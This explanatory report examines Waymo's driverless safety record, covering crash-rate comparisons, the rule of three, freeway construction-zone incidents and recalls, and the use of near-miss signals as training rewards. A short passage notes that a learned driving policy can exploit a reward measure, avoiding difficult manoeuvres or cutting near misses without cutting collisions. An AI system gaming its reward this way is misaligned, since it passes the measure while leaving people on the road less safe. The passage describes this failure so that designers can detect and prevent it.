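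The ratio of minor to serious events can also differ between drivers. Waymo's data imply that human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes for each one that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, of which about three were that serious, or one in 61. At the human ratio, about ten would have been. Waymo's true ratio is uncertain because three is a small number, but the human ratio is probably wrong for its cars.

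Using these signals as rewards creates further problems:

- A penalty for hard braking can make a car slower to brake for a child.
- A penalty for a short time to collision does not discourage tailgating at a steady speed.
- A penalty for each takeover can teach the car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, as Kendall and colleagues warned.

A designer can reduce these risks by keeping the penalty for collisions and adding the early warning as potential-based shaping. Tracking both near misses and collisions in simulation also helps. If near misses become rarer but collisions do not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the measure.

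### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven the most. It reports that, up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Both figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and the human ones from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, which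 were also 82 per cent rarer.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures combine crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead with those in which another driver hit it.

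Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. With zero crashes, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on a city's true crash rate at about three divided by the distance driven. The rates in the table are per 100 million km.

| City | Distance driven | Highest plausible Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 108 million km | 2.8 | 9.3 |
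| Austin | 34 million km | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| Atlanta | 14 million km | 21.6 | 13.7 |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence of an improvement, but the Atlanta result is compatible with a serious-crash rate well above that of human drivers. The count may also omit a few serious crashes, since Waymo classifies a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, but others can check it because the company publishes the underlying data. Its method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel rather than an error in the driving software.

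The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is not a very demanding standard. But newer cars do not seem to explain much of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, covering 40 million km, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

### Through the cones

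Waymo has driven much less on freeways than in cities, and its city record provides no evidence about how its cars perform there. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes at least 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones in April and May. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day.

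According to the report, the software in the Bay Area cases may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. ABC News reports in *Waymo driverless cars barred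 from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that the company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return.

Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a reward that penalised only collisions would not have penalised them. A penalty based on time to collision might not have applied either, if no worker was in the car's path. To discourage this behaviour, the reward would need a penalty for entering a closed road, and the car would have to recognise the closure.

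The incidents also show a weakness in the rule of three, which assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. All the cars in a fleet run similar software, so a situation that causes one to fail may cause seven to fail on the same day. New roads and software updates can also change the failure rate, which makes past kilometres less reliable for predicting future failures.

### Which part of the system made it safe?

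Waymo's record does not show how well reinforcement learning works, because the service includes much more than a trained policy. Staff can give a car information remotely when it encounters something unusual, and Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The company also decides where and in what weather its cars drive.

Waymo's recalls show how its software works together with maps, operating limits and staff. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps. After the spring construction incidents, Waymo changed its software, its procedures for planned closures and its use of remote staff. If flooding or construction incidents become rarer after such changes, better training may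 explain little of the improvement.

Failures are just as hard to trace to a training method. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus was still showing its stop signals. In the construction cases, the recall report does not specify whether the wrong priority came from a hand-written rule or from training. Either a badly weighted reward or a badly written rule could produce such a mistake.

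Companies' research papers show which methods they have tried, but not necessarily which ones control their cars. Waymo ran its 2022 experiment in simulation. Kendall and colleagues ran their 2018 experiment at Wayve, a British self-driving company, where a policy learned to follow a private lane. That is poor evidence of how Wayve trains its systems now. The Xiaomi team's road tests are more direct evidence, but only about its teacher.

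A fair comparison would need two fleets with the same sensors, maps, rules and remote staff, and driving policies that differed only in how they were trained. Suppose one fleet had Waymo's present rate of injury crashes and the other a rate 20 per cent lower. At the confidence levels Kalra and Paddock used, each fleet would have to drive about 670 million km to show the difference. Together, they would drive three times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had by June 2026.
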